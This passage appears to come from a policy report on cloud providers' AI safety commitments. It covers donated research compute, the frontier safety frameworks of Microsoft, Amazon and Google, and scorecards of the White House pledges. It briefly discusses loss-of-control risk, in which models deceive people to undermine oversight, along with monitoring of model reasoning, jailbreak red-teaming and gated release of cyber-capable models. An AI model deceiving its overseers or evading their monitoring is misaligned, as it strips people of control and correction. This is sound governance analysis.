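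The pledges with a stated dollar value add up to about $57 million. Only OpenAI's $1 million, less than 2% of the total, was reserved for safety and related topics, though researchers could also use the general donations for safety work.

### What the operations centre pays for

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. Instead, on 1 September 2026, NSF announced an award of $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. By then the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The 900 includes educators as well as research teams, and NSF counts more than 800 research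 projects.

The award pays for people and software. The centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing, build a single website for applications, train and support users, and take over tasks from the pilot's separate teams. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids, ruled out spending the money on research, on buying or running the computers researchers use, or on holding competitions for new resources. NSF will review the centre's performance after two years.

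The award therefore adds no GPUs for research. It provides $7 million a year, compared with more than $400 million a year in the task force's plan. The centre could make existing machines much more useful, because a good website and support staff matter a lot to a university that has never used a supercomputer. But the supply of computing will still depend on other federal programmes and on what companies choose to give.

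In August 2026, NSF announced $100 million of that federal money for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, which are meant to give more researchers access to computing and data. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) noted that Congress had neither fully authorised nor fully funded NAIRR by that June.

### The providers' own academic programmes

Microsoft's main programme for its promise on model access is Accelerating Foundation Models Research, which gives academics credits to use models hosted on Azure. Through NAIRR's Deep Partnerships scheme, Microsoft also offered up to $3.5 million in Azure credits for work on scientific "grand challenges", according to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*. It is unclear whether these credits are part of the original $20 million.

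Microsoft accepts applications for its general NAIRR credits from universities, non-profits, public agencies and some small businesses. It encourages teams from rural areas and minority-serving institutions to apply, which is consistent with its 2023 statement about reaching a diverse range of institutions. An outsider would need the number of awards by type of institution to judge whether the credits reached those institutions.

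Google gives academics small amounts of general cloud credit and, through the TPU Research Cloud, free use of its own AI chips. In 2024 Amazon announced Build on Trainium, a $110 million programme that gives university researchers credits for Amazon's own AI chips. That sum is more than five times Microsoft's NAIRR pledge. The programme also benefits Amazon commercially more than a general donation would, because researchers who write software for its chips make them more attractive to paying customers.

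All these programmes announce the amount they give, but an award is useful only if the researcher can start work. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten academic access programmes, including NAIRR, several from OpenAI and Anthropic, and one in which Stanford distributes Google Cloud credits. Nine stated who could apply, but six didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Five to seven of the ten, depending on how one reads the terms, left it unclear who would be liable for misuse.

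Lavinda used language models to code the documents. The two coding passes often differed on matters of interpretation but agreed on the missing durations and measures, so those findings are the most reliable.

Lavinda also describes winning a 25-seat AI workspace for her research group. Her university required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even a free AI tool. She submitted a request, received an automatic ticket, and had no substantive answer 18 days later. One case can't show how common such delays are, but it shows why a company shouldn't count an award as access. Lavinda suggests that programmes track how many awards lead to any use, and how long that takes. A provider could collect both figures from its own account records with little effort.

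### Publicly owned computing in Britain, the EU and California

A government can avoid relying on donations by buying its own machines. Britain has gone further in this than the United States has with NAIRR. It spent £250 million on the first stage of its AI Research Resource, which paid for two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Scientists, public bodies, start-ups and small firms can use them for free, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

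Isambard-AI has 5,448 GPUs of a type slightly newer than the H100. The public systems that Dahan and colleagues list for NAIRR together have about 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation, along with many older ones, and NAIRR shares these systems with other users. Running constantly, Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year, almost ten times what Microsoft's credits would buy in total at list price, and on faster chips.

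*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises a government-commissioned evaluation of the resource by the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities had used it for 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said it had led to new innovations, products or services. That last figure is self-reported, and users have good reason to praise computing they get for free. The evaluators also found that capacity had met demand so far but was starting to look tight, partly because the government had begun offering computing to start-ups through its Sovereign AI fund.

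Public machines also age quickly, so a government that buys only one will have an outdated machine within a few years. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. Britain plans to expand the resource at least 20-fold by 2030 and has committed £1 billion, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026).

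The EU and its member states fund supercomputers across the continent through a body called EuroHPC. Nineteen sites have been chosen as "AI factories", which combine computing with technical help for researchers and small companies. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GPUs, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI, although it also runs climate models and other scientific work.

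California has so far ordered only a plan for a public computing cluster. SB 53 set up a consortium to design the cluster, called CalCompute, which would preferably be part of the University of California. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027. The law made this work conditional on the legislature funding it, and didn't include money to build the cluster.

| | Stage in late 2026 | Who supplies the computing | Main weakness |
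|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Moving from pilot to permanent programme | Federal agencies and company donors | No large budget of its own for hardware |
| Britain's AI Research Resource | Two supercomputers running, more planned | The government | Growing competition for time |
| EU's AI factories | 19 sites selected, at different stages | The EU and member states | Researchers share the machines with companies and other sciences |
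| CalCompute | Design stage | Not yet decided | No money to build it in the law that created it |

Publicly owned computers don't give researchers access to closed models. Someone using Isambard-AI can study any model with public weights in detail, but still needs permission from OpenAI or Google to examine the internals of their closed models. A government that wants independent testing of frontier models therefore has to buy computers and also negotiate or legislate for model access.

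### Whether donated credits tie researchers to the donor

Critics of donated computing worry that researchers who depend on a company will avoid embarrassing it. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who argues that this pressure exists even if the company never censors anyone. A researcher may choose a safer topic because their computing credits come up for renewal next year.

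Adan and colleagues looked for such dependence in 12 projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. Teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding and model access behind them were at most partly independent. This finding partly follows from the study's definitions. The researchers classified provider credits as only partly under a team's control, because the provider can withdraw them, but charitable grants as fully under the team's control. The study is good evidence that dependence is common, but it doesn't show that dependent teams reached different conclusions.

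The evidence is clearer that donors influence what researchers study. Microsoft was particularly interested in drug discovery, new materials and chip design for its Deep Partnerships, according to UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure*. These subjects are worthwhile, but research on them is unlikely to produce unwelcome findings about Microsoft's own AI. Nvidia wrote that it would use researchers' insights to improve its technology. Donors can reasonably expect some benefit, and the public benefits too, because Microsoft's scheme asks teams to publish their results and share project materials where possible.

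The committee that matches projects to machines in the NAIRR pilot includes a representative of every organisation that supplies the machines. A researcher who wants to use Azure to expose a flaw in a Microsoft product may therefore have to show Microsoft the plan in advance. The pilot's managers evidently recognised this problem, because applicants who ask only for government machines can keep their proposals hidden from the companies. There is no public evidence that a company has blocked a critical project, though researchers who were put off applying would not appear in any record.

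The evidence on sponsorship is better in medicine. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by the maker of a drug or device reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. The comparison is fair for a team that tests Azure's models with Azure credits, but much less relevant to a team that uses the credits to map permafrost, because Microsoft has no obvious stake in the result.

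Government funding also carries risks. Government Executive reports that in April 2025 NSF began terminating grants that the Department of Government Efficiency had judged too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, including some for work on detecting deepfakes. A researcher who moved from donated credits to a public machine to gain independence might still face pressure, from the government instead of the donor.

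On this evidence, donated credits seem fine for most science but poorly suited to testing the donor's own products. Public machines, charitable grants or a rival's credits are better for that. Using more than one source also helps, because a team that loses one supplier can carry on with another. An intermediary gives some protection too, by putting some distance between the donor and the researcher. For example, the San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC, 2024) described how its CloudBank service would manage the AWS and Azure credits for NAIRR.

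### Terms that protect critical research

A supplier's ordinary terms of use can deter researchers from testing its models even when they get computing elsewhere. AI companies commonly forbid users to get around a model's safeguards, which red-teamers have to try to do. Many also forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing models, which can worry academics who train small models for research. A company that enforced these rules strictly could close a researcher's account in the middle of a project.

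In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for a "safe harbor" for people who test AI in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts. Existing legal protection is incomplete. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal law on computer crime. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

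A cloud provider that wanted its access programme to support critical work could commit to the following terms:

1. It will state the size of the programme in GPU-hours on a named chip, as well as in dollars, and the date by which it will have made the awards.
2. An outside panel will choose the projects. No employee of the provider will see a proposal to test the provider's own products, or those of a company it has invested in, until the panel has made its decision.
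3. The provider will not sue researchers or withdraw their access for good-faith testing, as long as they protect personal data and avoid harming real users.
4. Researchers may publish without approval. The provider may ask for a delay of up to 90 days if it needs to fix a dangerous flaw first.
5. Each team will keep access to the model version it is testing until the project ends. If the provider has to withdraw that version, it will give six months' notice.
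6. Every year the provider will publish the number of applications, refusals and awards, the share of the computing that teams used, the typical time from award to first use, and the number of projects that tested its own models.

Companies have most reason to resist the third term, because an attacker could pose as a researcher. A provider can reduce this risk by checking applicants' identities, limiting the protection to registered accounts and keeping logs. NAIRR already requires applicants to use an institutional email address and publishes the names of project leaders. A host such as Microsoft also can't waive OpenAI's rights, so it would have to negotiate matching protection from each developer whose models it includes, or tell researchers which models the promise doesn't cover.

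## Commitments on the most capable models, as developer and as host

A laboratory that promises to test its models and hold back the dangerous ones has the control it needs to keep that promise. A cloud provider has that control only over the models it trained itself. Microsoft, for example, hosts OpenAI models but can't decide how OpenAI trains or tests them. A provider may also sell access to a rival's model and run it in the same data centre as its own. It can then often see who is using the rival's model, and it can cut off their access.

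### Who does what for a hosted model

In July 2023, Microsoft promised to refer customers to whatever red-team results OpenAI made available, which left both the testing and the decision to publish with OpenAI. If OpenAI had published nothing about a model, Microsoft could have sold it anyway without breaking its promise. For documentation, Microsoft similarly said it would use OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and tests, and would write similar documents for models it had trained itself.

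In practice, Microsoft was doing more than this. In its paper for the UK summit that autumn, Microsoft (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board that it had run jointly with OpenAI since 2021. The two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. The board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, and Microsoft then separately reviewed its own products that used them.

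| Task | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Red-teams it | Takes part in the joint board's review |
| Describe it to customers | Writes the system card | Refers customers to OpenAI's documents and writes its own for the Azure service |
| Block harmful requests | Trains the model to refuse them | Runs a content filter on Azure |
| Secure the data centre | Relies on Microsoft | Protects the machines and the model weights |
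| Test finished products | Tests its own, such as ChatGPT | Tests its own, such as Bing Chat |

Microsoft's July 2023 list doesn't cover who would withdraw a hosted model that proved dangerous after release. The joint board also had at least one lapse. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tried out an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board reviewed the tests. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

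Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), its current policy on dangerous capabilities, doesn't mention the board. Microsoft's 2023 promise about red-team results named only OpenAI's models. Azure now also carries models from many other companies, and customers who rent those models have no equivalent promise.

### What Microsoft asked governments to require

In 2023 Microsoft wanted a new regulator to license both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Developers above a threshold would have to assess each model for dangerous abilities and have their own staff and outside experts test it at several points before release. The risks they found would determine how freely they could release it.

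Microsoft argued that a regulator couldn't enforce these rules effectively without also reaching the data centres. Microsoft proposed that a licensed operator should:

1. protect models from attack, and exchange information on threats with the developer and the regulator;
2. know which customers are using a model for sensitive purposes;
3. help to enforce export controls;
4. be able to step in if an AI system running critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, behaves dangerously.

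The second item is the "know-your-customer" check, which Microsoft borrowed from banking, where banks have to verify who their customers are and watch their transactions for signs of crime. In Microsoft's version, the duty would fall on whichever company deals directly with the customer. Microsoft would check a firm that rents an OpenAI model through Azure, and OpenAI would check a firm that comes to it directly. If the firm on Azure built an app and sold it to 1,000 businesses, that firm would have to check those businesses, and Microsoft might never learn who they were. Microsoft acknowledged that it hadn't worked out who should collect and keep the data. It also suggested that operators could report any customer whose use of computing looked like a large training run.

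Licensing data centres is a sensible idea in some ways, because they are expensive, hard to hide and owned by fairly few companies. It would also suit Microsoft, which could meet strict security conditions much more easily than a small competitor. The pledges require little of Microsoft, because it promised to support licensing and customer checks but did not promise to begin the checks before a law required them.

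### What followed

The United States has never created this licensing regime. It came closest with the reporting duties in President Biden's October 2023 order. The order also required the Department of Commerce to find out when foreign customers trained powerful models on American clouds.

In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report any foreign customer that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The rule still wasn't final when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation ended the existing duties and removed the main legal basis for the proposed reports on foreign training runs. The proposed identity checks kept their legal basis, a separate order that Trump had signed at the end of his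 first term.

Since 19 November 2026, the government has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips abroad instead of importing them. To comply, a provider has to know who its large customers are, so the rule in effect requires a kind of know-your-customer check. However, the rule applies based on who gets the computing, not what they do with it, so an American company could train a dangerous model on the same chips without triggering it.

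Microsoft supported licensing in 2023, and went further that October by backing a "globally coordinated" regime. It is unclear whether it still wants licensing. It doesn't appear to have withdrawn its support, but its 2026 framework discusses work with governments on testing and risk thresholds without mentioning a licence. In its latest annual report, Microsoft said it was concerned both that "overly broad or prescriptive regulation could slow innovation" and that gaps in regulation could undermine trust. The Senate bill that would let the government block unsafe models gives Microsoft an opportunity to state its current position.

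### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out which risks the company would consider intolerable, how it would test for them, and what it would do if a model came too close to posing them. Each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its own threshold.

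The Seoul commitments went well beyond the White House commitments of 2023, under which companies had to test their models but didn't have to do anything in particular about a bad result. The main weakness of the Seoul commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds. The text also refers to companies' own frontier models and leaves unclear whether a model that a company only hosts counts as one of them.

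All three cloud providers have published frameworks for their most capable models. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks, but it doesn't apply to hosts, so what a host does about a rival's dangerous model is still mostly voluntary.

### Three frameworks compared

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all 12 cover accountability and how the company will update the policy. Nine, including those of the three cloud providers, also cover how often the company will test its models. The providers' policies differ much more in substance than in the topics they cover. The table compares Microsoft's current framework with Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which Google's AI laboratory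 updated in April.

| | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment |
| Thresholds | Four levels, from low to critical, for the first three risks and none yet for the other two | One for each risk | At least one "critical" level for each area, and lower "tracked" levels for weapons and misalignment |
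| If a model crosses one | Reduce the risk to medium or low, or pause development and deployment | No deployment without adequate safeguards | No external release until Google judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Who decides | Executive officers or their delegates | Senior leadership | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Hosted models | Only if Microsoft has substantially fine-tuned them | Not covered | Not mentioned |

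The companies set their thresholds at quite different levels. Suppose a model can do several days of office work without help, correcting its own mistakes, but can't run an AI laboratory. Microsoft would rate its autonomy as a high risk and have to reduce that risk before release. The same model would fall well short of Amazon's nearest threshold, which is the ability to replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. A model reaches Google's lowest threshold for AI research when it has already made AI progress much faster than in the past. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably close to or past Microsoft's threshold.

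The frameworks also differ on which activities they restrict. Microsoft would pause both development and deployment, whereas Amazon promises only to withhold deployment, so it could keep training a more capable version. Google's rules on safeguards for misuse apply to external releases but not to internal use or further development. For models that could speed up AI research, Google's rules also cover risky internal uses. Internal use matters because a company's own staff may use a model for months before anyone outside can.

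All three companies consider what is already available elsewhere, and Google's framework is the most explicit about this. If another company's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own would add little risk. This is partly reasonable, because withholding a dangerous model does less good when an equally capable one is already public. But one careless release could then lower the standard for everyone. A company could reduce this problem by publishing a notice whenever it relied on a rival's release to justify its own.

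Amazon is the clearest about who sees a bad test result. Its testers report to the company's lawyers, the chief security officer and the senior vice-president for the team that built the model, who has an obvious interest in launching it. Senior leaders then make a "go/no-go decision". Google's text doesn't identify its governance function, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the right people had approved a release. None of the three companies gives anyone outside it a veto.

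Amazon's framework is also a poor fit for its newest model. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download, run on their own machines and customise (Amazon, 2026). Several of the framework's safeguards, including filters on requests and answers and strict control of access to the weights, do little for a model like this. Amazon doesn't need these safeguards if Ergo is below every threshold. Amazon promised to publish information about its safety evaluation with each frontier launch, so customers can ask to see the results for Ergo.

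### What Microsoft changed in 2026

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covered only weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. In February 2026 the company added harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control, for example through deception, so that people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down.

It is good that Microsoft now lists this risk, but the addition has little effect yet. Microsoft has set no levels for it and is still researching how to test for it before release and how much risk to accept, so nothing in the framework determines when a model is too hard to control to release. Google has gone somewhat further by setting a threshold for models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out serious damage to human control. Once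 a model reaches that threshold, Google promises periodic risk assessments that also cover risky internal uses.

Microsoft's 2026 revision also dropped the 2025 version's mention of a relevant safeguard, automatic monitoring of a model's written reasoning. This is one of the few practical ways to catch a model planning to deceive people. Microsoft may still do this monitoring without telling the public.

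Other changes affect which models Microsoft tests and how often.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models get a first check | Those that Microsoft expects to have frontier capabilities, and any trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those that frontier AI laws cover, such as the EU's AI Act and SB 53, and substantially fine-tuned models |
| Repeat of the full assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in the model's risk |
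| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

The new scope could bring in more models, because the EU's threshold is a tenth of Microsoft's old figure, but it also ties the framework to laws that legislatures can narrow. The new commitment on repeat assessments is looser, although Microsoft still repeats the quicker first check every six months. In its annual report, Microsoft wrote that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If so, it may still repeat full assessments every six months without promising to, or it may not have been doing so before the change.

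### When a hosted model crosses the line

Suppose a laboratory develops a model that helps moderately skilled hackers find new flaws in important software and automate attacks on them, then offers it to all three clouds. The model would cross Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks and reach at least Microsoft's high level. It would probably also reach Google's critical level if Google expected the attacks to cause severe harm. The table shows what each host's published texts commit it to.

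| Host | If the host trained the model | If another laboratory trained it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Reduce the risk to medium or low before release, or pause | For OpenAI's models, refer customers to OpenAI's red-team results |
| Amazon | Don't deploy it until safeguards work and senior leaders approve | No promise in the framework |
| Google | Don't release it externally until the governance function accepts the remaining risk | No promise in the framework |

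The danger to the public would be the same whether a cloud provider developed the model or only hosted it. For a hosted model, the laboratory's own framework would still apply, and the host could refuse or restrict the model, but none of the three frameworks commits the host to doing either.

Microsoft's exception for fine-tuned models makes little difference here. It applies when Microsoft's fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computing as the original training did, which is far more than ordinary customisation needs. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, Microsoft could use up to 10^26 before the framework applied. If Microsoft doesn't know how much computing another company used to train the model, the limit is a third of 10^25, about one-thirtieth as much.

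In April 2026, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that AWS would host the first of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, but only for an approved list of organisations. Companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, Amy Herzog explained AWS's reasoning. She wanted defenders to have these models without giving attackers advanced capabilities before companies and governments could protect themselves.

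In June 2026 Anthropic released the next version in two forms. AWS (2026) made Claude Fable 5, which has safety classifiers to block dangerous uses, generally available to customers. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those classifiers, went only to the small group that already had the preview. According to AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*, customers must accept both AWS's terms and a separate licence for the model.

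AWS therefore acted cautiously without having promised to. It described the April restrictions as a joint approach with Anthropic, so it is hard to tell whether AWS would have imposed them if Anthropic had wanted a wide release. AWS also doesn't appear to have said whether it tested Mythos against Amazon's own thresholds, and Amazon focused its report to the OECD on its own Nova models.

The way a customer reaches a model also affects who can spot misuse. AWS offers Fable 5 through two services and advertises that one of them, Bedrock, keeps customers' data within AWS. This is good for privacy, but it may mean that only the host can see that a customer is planning an attack. Anthropic would then depend partly on AWS to keep any promise to monitor misuse.

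### A promise that a host could make

Hosts have some good reasons not to duplicate the developer's duties. The developer knows how it trained the model and has usually tested it for months, so having three clouds fully retest it would be slow and wasteful. A host that sells its own models could also use safety as an excuse to keep a better rival off its platform.

But a host doesn't need to repeat the tests to make a useful promise. It could commit to the following:

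1. Before it sells another company's frontier model, it will obtain the developer's test results for every risk in its own framework, and publish a list of any that are missing.
2. If the results put the model above one of its thresholds, the people who decide on its own models will decide whether to host this one, and on what conditions.
3. It will sell a model above a threshold only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, unless safeguards bring the risk back below the threshold.
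4. It will agree in writing with the developer who monitors misuse, how quickly each will warn the other, and who can suspend a customer or the whole model.

Under the third item, Microsoft would itself carry out the know-your-customer checks it supported in 2023, and AWS's approved list for Mythos suggests this is practical for at least a small number of customers. To guard against unfair treatment of rivals, the host could apply the same thresholds to its own models and give any developer it refuses a written reason. It would also help if someone outside the sales team made the decision. Amazon and Google have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI, so a host may be too keen to sell a partner's model as well as too reluctant to sell a competitor's.

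## How to score whether a company kept its commitments

Someone has to check later whether a company kept the promises it made as a developer or host. Wang and colleagues did this for the eight White House commitments by scoring all 16 signatories on what each had disclosed by 31 December 2024. Their method has some weaknesses, but with a few changes it also works for the commitments that only Microsoft made.

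### From eight commitments to 30 indicators

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions based on excerpts from the White House text. For example, the seventh commitment includes "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", and each of those four phrases became an indicator.

The researchers then wrote down what would count as a yes. To get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google got the point because its team reviews products before launch. Microsoft didn't, because the researchers found nothing comparable beyond a responsible AI council.

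Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators required 480 judgements. Two people can agree more easily on a yes or no than on a mark out of ten, but yes-or-no scoring gives a company that barely meets an indicator the same point as one that far exceeds it.

Some of the White House's wording was too vague for any criteria to work well. The researchers decided to credit any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct contradicted it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

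### Evidence and disagreements

The researchers used only information that companies had deliberately published about themselves. They first collected each company's main documents, such as model cards, technical reports and blog posts. For each company and indicator, they then asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, what the company had done since the start of 2023, and read the pages it linked to.

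The scoring excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis. This treats companies equally, because each controls what it publishes, but bad news rarely lowers a score as a result. For example, the New York Times's report on Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India couldn't count against the company.

For indicators about a particular model, the researchers scored each company's flagship: Gemini for Google, Nova for Amazon and Phi-4 for Microsoft. Phi-4 is an odd test of Microsoft, because customers mostly know the company for selling OpenAI's models. It is also small and almost certainly less powerful overall than the best models on the market. The July 2023 text covered only models beyond the industry frontier, so read literally it required no report on Phi-4. The researchers chose flagships partly because the September text refers to each company's own most advanced model.

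Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four then discussed the other 117 and settled on a score for each.

The scorers gave the same answer 75.6% of the time, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But slightly more than half of the final answers were yes, and two people answering at random in those proportions would agree about 50% of the time. The scorers therefore achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. They disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so a gap of one or two points between companies means very little. The researchers published every score with its justification, so anyone can rescore the companies.

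### The results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with 4 (13.3%). Apple had signed the commitments only about five months before the cutoff, while OpenAI had signed 17 months before it.

The final published paper gives the average score as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results section, while the abstract on the journal's web page gives 52%. The 53.3% figure is the best one to use because it matches the full score table, where the points add up to 256 out of 480.

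The average score for protecting model weights was much lower, at 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. The figures differ because the score table gives Palantir full marks, while the abstract counts it among the companies that scored zero.

The table shows the points that Wang and colleagues gave the three cloud providers.

| Commitment | Indicators | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
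| Red-teaming | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Marks on AI-generated content | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Help with society's problems | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **30** | **22 (73.3%)** | **23 (76.7%)** | **20 (66.7%)** |

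Google, Amazon and Microsoft all did well on marking AI-generated content and fairly well on public reporting. Google and Amazon each missed only one reporting point, because they described their adversarial tests without giving the results. Microsoft gave results for Phi-4 but lost one point because its published safety evaluations didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and another because the researchers found no reporting on societal risks.

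None of the three earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

### How the weighting changes the ranking

Every indicator counts equally towards the total, so a commitment with more indicators has more weight. Public reporting has seven, or 23% of the total, while rewards for reporting flaws have two, or 7%. The White House text gives no basis for treating public reporting as three and a half times as important. The weights come from how many separate requirements the researchers found in each passage.

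A simple check is to give each of the eight commitments the same weight. For Google, this means taking its percentage on each commitment and averaging them:

(66.7 + 75 + 33.3 + 50 + 100 + 85.7 + 100 + 66.7) ÷ 8 = 72.2%

Google's score falls by 4.5 points, mainly because its weak results on security and flaw reporting now count for more. The same calculation gives Microsoft 73.5% and Amazon 60.7%. Microsoft moves ahead of Google, and Amazon falls further behind both.

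Google's lead over Microsoft depends on the weighting, so it would be wrong to report that Google kept its commitments better. Amazon comes third under both methods. Equal weighting isn't obviously better, because it makes each of the two flaw-reporting indicators worth 6.25 percentage points, so a single disputed judgement could change a company's score substantially.

Companies that didn't make audio or image models also automatically got the points for marking such content. Anthropic got four points this way, and its score would fall from 80% to 77% without those indicators. Inflection's would fall from 37% to 27%. Amazon got one point because Nova didn't produce audio, and would lose about one percentage point. It would be better to leave out indicators that don't apply.

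Companies also earned points for belonging to certain organisations. All 16 got one point for belonging to the government-run US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes all three cloud providers, got two more because the forum exists partly to share information about risks. Belonging to such a forum is part of what the companies promised, but it doesn't show that any of them shared anything useful.

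### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had met the indicator. The company may have broken the commitment, or it may have kept it without saying so publicly. Only the sixth of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could stay silent about the others without breaking a promise.

Google got a zero for securing model weights because the researchers found no information on how it protected Gemini's. It would be surprising if Google had no such protection. Publishing too much about security can help attackers, but at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

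Amazon's zero for outside red-teaming is another example. The researchers had found no relevant evidence by the end of 2024. Four weeks later, Schrantz (2025) answered questions about the commitments in an email on Amazon's behalf, writing that Amazon had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for Nova, including methods for biological risks and deception by models. The email makes it less likely that Amazon had done nothing, although developing methods with other companies isn't quite the same as having outsiders test the model.

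A score of one can also be doubtful. Google got a point for limiting access to model weights because it said it restricts access to staff who need it for their work. Cohere made a similar statement about its cloud infrastructure but got a zero because the statement didn't specifically cover model weights. If the researchers had been as strict with Google, it would have tied with Microsoft on 22 points.

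A scorer can avoid much of this confusion by using four verdicts instead of two:

1. "met", when evidence shows that the company did what it promised;
2. "not met", when evidence shows that it didn't;
3. "not shown", when there is too little evidence either way;
4. "not triggered", when the promise depended on something that never happened.

This makes the totals less tidy, but readers can then distinguish a company that failed from one that said nothing.

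### What Wang and colleagues recommended

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state precisely what the goal is and what evidence would be enough to show that a company had reached it. They also want each commitment to apply to a particular company or a particular role in the supply chain. Finally, they want the public to be able to verify commitments, for example through a report from each company six months after signing.

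The recommendation about roles matters most for cloud providers. None of the 30 indicators covers what a host should do about another company's model, so the researchers had to improvise. They counted a tool for checking images from OpenAI's DALL-E towards Microsoft's score, but when scoring whether Microsoft shared information with the government, they looked for information about Microsoft's own models.

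Wang and colleagues praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done. Microsoft's 2023 paper for the UK summit similarly linked nine areas of its practice to the White House commitments and to its own additional ones. Such documents save a scorer a lot of searching, but the company still chooses what to count. For example, Microsoft cited its AI Red Team in 2023 as progress on the White House commitment to red-teaming. The team is independent of the people who build the products, which is all that Microsoft's own promise requires for high-risk systems. The White House commitment also requires outside experts, and Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft no point for that requirement.

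### Other scorecards

A year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a site that tracks AI companies' safety efforts, gave a harsher assessment. He said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Microsoft and Google both paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but their programmes excluded "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards.

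Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft full marks for its reward programmes, partly because it had created a new one for AI. Stein-Perlman accepted that even a programme with large exclusions arguably complies, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a scorer should also judge quality. The White House text gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of the flaws companies should reward people for finding, so a stricter scorer could reasonably have withheld a point.

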